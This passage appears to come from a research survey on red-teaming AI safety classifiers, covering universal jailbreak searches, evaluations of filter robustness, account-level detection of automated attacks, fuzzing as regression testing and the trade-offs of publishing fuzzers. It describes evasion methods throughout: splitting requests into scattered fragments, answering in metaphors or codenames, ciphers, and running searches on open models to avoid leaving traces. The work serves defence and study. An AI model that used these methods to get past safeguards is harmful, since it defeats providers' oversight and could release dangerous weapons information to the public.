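| 2026 final version | Over 1,700 hours of red-teaming | No universal jailbreak | Flagged 0.05% | Over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier |

The best-known result from 2025, 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, came from a prototype that refused too many requests for ordinary use. The low refusal rate came from a later version with smaller models and a new constitution covering chemical weapons, so combining the two results would overstate what either version achieved. The evidence for the 2026 system is stronger because Cunningham and colleagues report both its red-teaming and its effect on real traffic.

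Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that red-teaming of the prototype took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

### What still got past the filters

The prototype's testers did get some harmful information. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no tester got answers to more than six of the ten questions.

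Later tests found the older design vulnerable to two kinds of obfuscation. In the first, testers broke a request into fragments, scattered them through harmless material and had the model reassemble them. This hides the request in a longer context, but it depends on splitting the request rather than on length. In the second, the model answered in metaphors or innocuous names. Anthropic later built the exchange classifier to catch such answers.

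These disguises also made the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% with one such attack and 49% with another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design. Four of them drew out answers to all eight test questions in at least half the usual detail, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of these four. With the exchange classifier, they found one such attack, which took 100 hours. Adding a first stage that uses less compute left the rate of serious vulnerabilities almost unchanged, at five in 569,000 queries.

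In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a few elaborate ciphers still got past Anthropic's current filter more than half the time, though they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic reported that an automated search could still produce universal jailbreaks against these filters. Davies and colleagues at the Institute propose adding batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many queries, to filters that check one exchange at a time.

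### Detecting the search

A provider can use the number of flags on an account as evidence of an attack, as well as filtering each exchange separately. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. A user who sends 1,000 harmless messages would expect half a flag on average. An automated search might get hundreds of flags in the same number of queries, so the provider could suspend accounts at, say, 20 flags and affect few honest users. Some honest users would get more false flags than others, since a biology teacher is more likely than most people to trigger a filter for biological weapons. A person should probably review such cases before the provider closes an account.

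The search by Davies and colleagues used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filters and 800,000 against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The companies had exempted the researchers' accounts from enforcement, and the researchers say that the repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned. The results therefore show that the filters have exploitable weaknesses, but not that an ordinary customer could have completed the search.

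The two searches cost only about $330 and $210, far below the cost Vassilev wants attackers to face, so the main obstacle is the number of queries rather than the cost.

Unit 42 recommends rate limits, strong authentication and logs that record repeated probing, unusually varied prompts and repeated near misses. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 660 days to send 660,000 queries. An attacker with 100 accounts would need about a week. Rate limits therefore work best when a provider can recognise accounts that belong to the same person, for example by their payment details or similar prompts.

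Monitoring also has to catch the search before it succeeds, because a finished universal jailbreak can work on new questions in a few attempts, from an account with no history of flags. An attacker can also do most of the search on another model. TriageFuzz, which ranks prompts on an open model, sent the target no more than 25 queries per question, which would leave far fewer traces than a search of several hundred thousand queries.

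None of this helps when an attacker runs an open model privately, because there is no account to suspend and no provider to read the logs.

### Fuzzing as a regression test

Software developers rerun old tests after each change to check that a fault hasn't returned, a practice called regression testing. Unit 42's advice to repeat fuzzing after each change applies the same idea to language models.

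A change meant as an improvement can easily make something else worse. Prompt Guard 2 scored much lower on encoded attacks than Meta's first Prompt Guard. An application developer who switched to the newer guard and checked only an ordinary benchmark would have missed this.

Saved prompts are easy to rerun, but they become less informative once a developer has trained on them, as the results for Omni-Judge show. A regression test therefore also needs a fresh search, using the same query limit and judge each time. If the judge changes along with the model, the developer can't tell which one caused a change in the success rate.

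The test has to be large enough to detect a change. If 5 of 100 prompts got through before an update and 10 of 100 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance. If 50 of 1,000 got through before and 100 of 1,000 afterwards, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Measuring false refusals requires even larger samples, because good filters rarely refuse harmless prompts. At the rates reported for Anthropic's filters, 10,000 harmless prompts would produce about 5 refusals with the newer system and 38 with the older one. A sample of 500 might produce none with either.

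### Publishing fuzzers

A published fuzzer helps attackers as well as developers. Goel and colleagues defend publishing their methods on the grounds that the methods are fairly simple and that earlier papers had already described similar ones. They planned to share their jailbreak templates only with verified researchers.

This compromise is reasonable but limited. Withholding templates stops people who would only copy and paste them, but it does little to stop someone who can run the fuzzer, which needed about 20 queries per success on GPT-4o. Small developers probably gain the most from having the fuzzer, because they are less able to build one themselves.

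The case for withholding details is stronger when a method is hard to reproduce. The search by Davies and colleagues took months of research, and they withheld the human-written jailbreaks they used and some improvements to the search's efficiency. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed the results. Sharma and colleagues likewise kept some details of Anthropic's filters private.

Restrictions on releasing the strings work only if everyone involved observes them. Li and colleagues said in the first version of their paper that they would not release strings that others could misuse, but Unit 42 printed several examples in its public report. Li and colleagues now plan to release the full collection through a registration scheme. Developers could use it to retrain their judges, but anyone who obtained a copy could try the strings on judges that had not been fixed.
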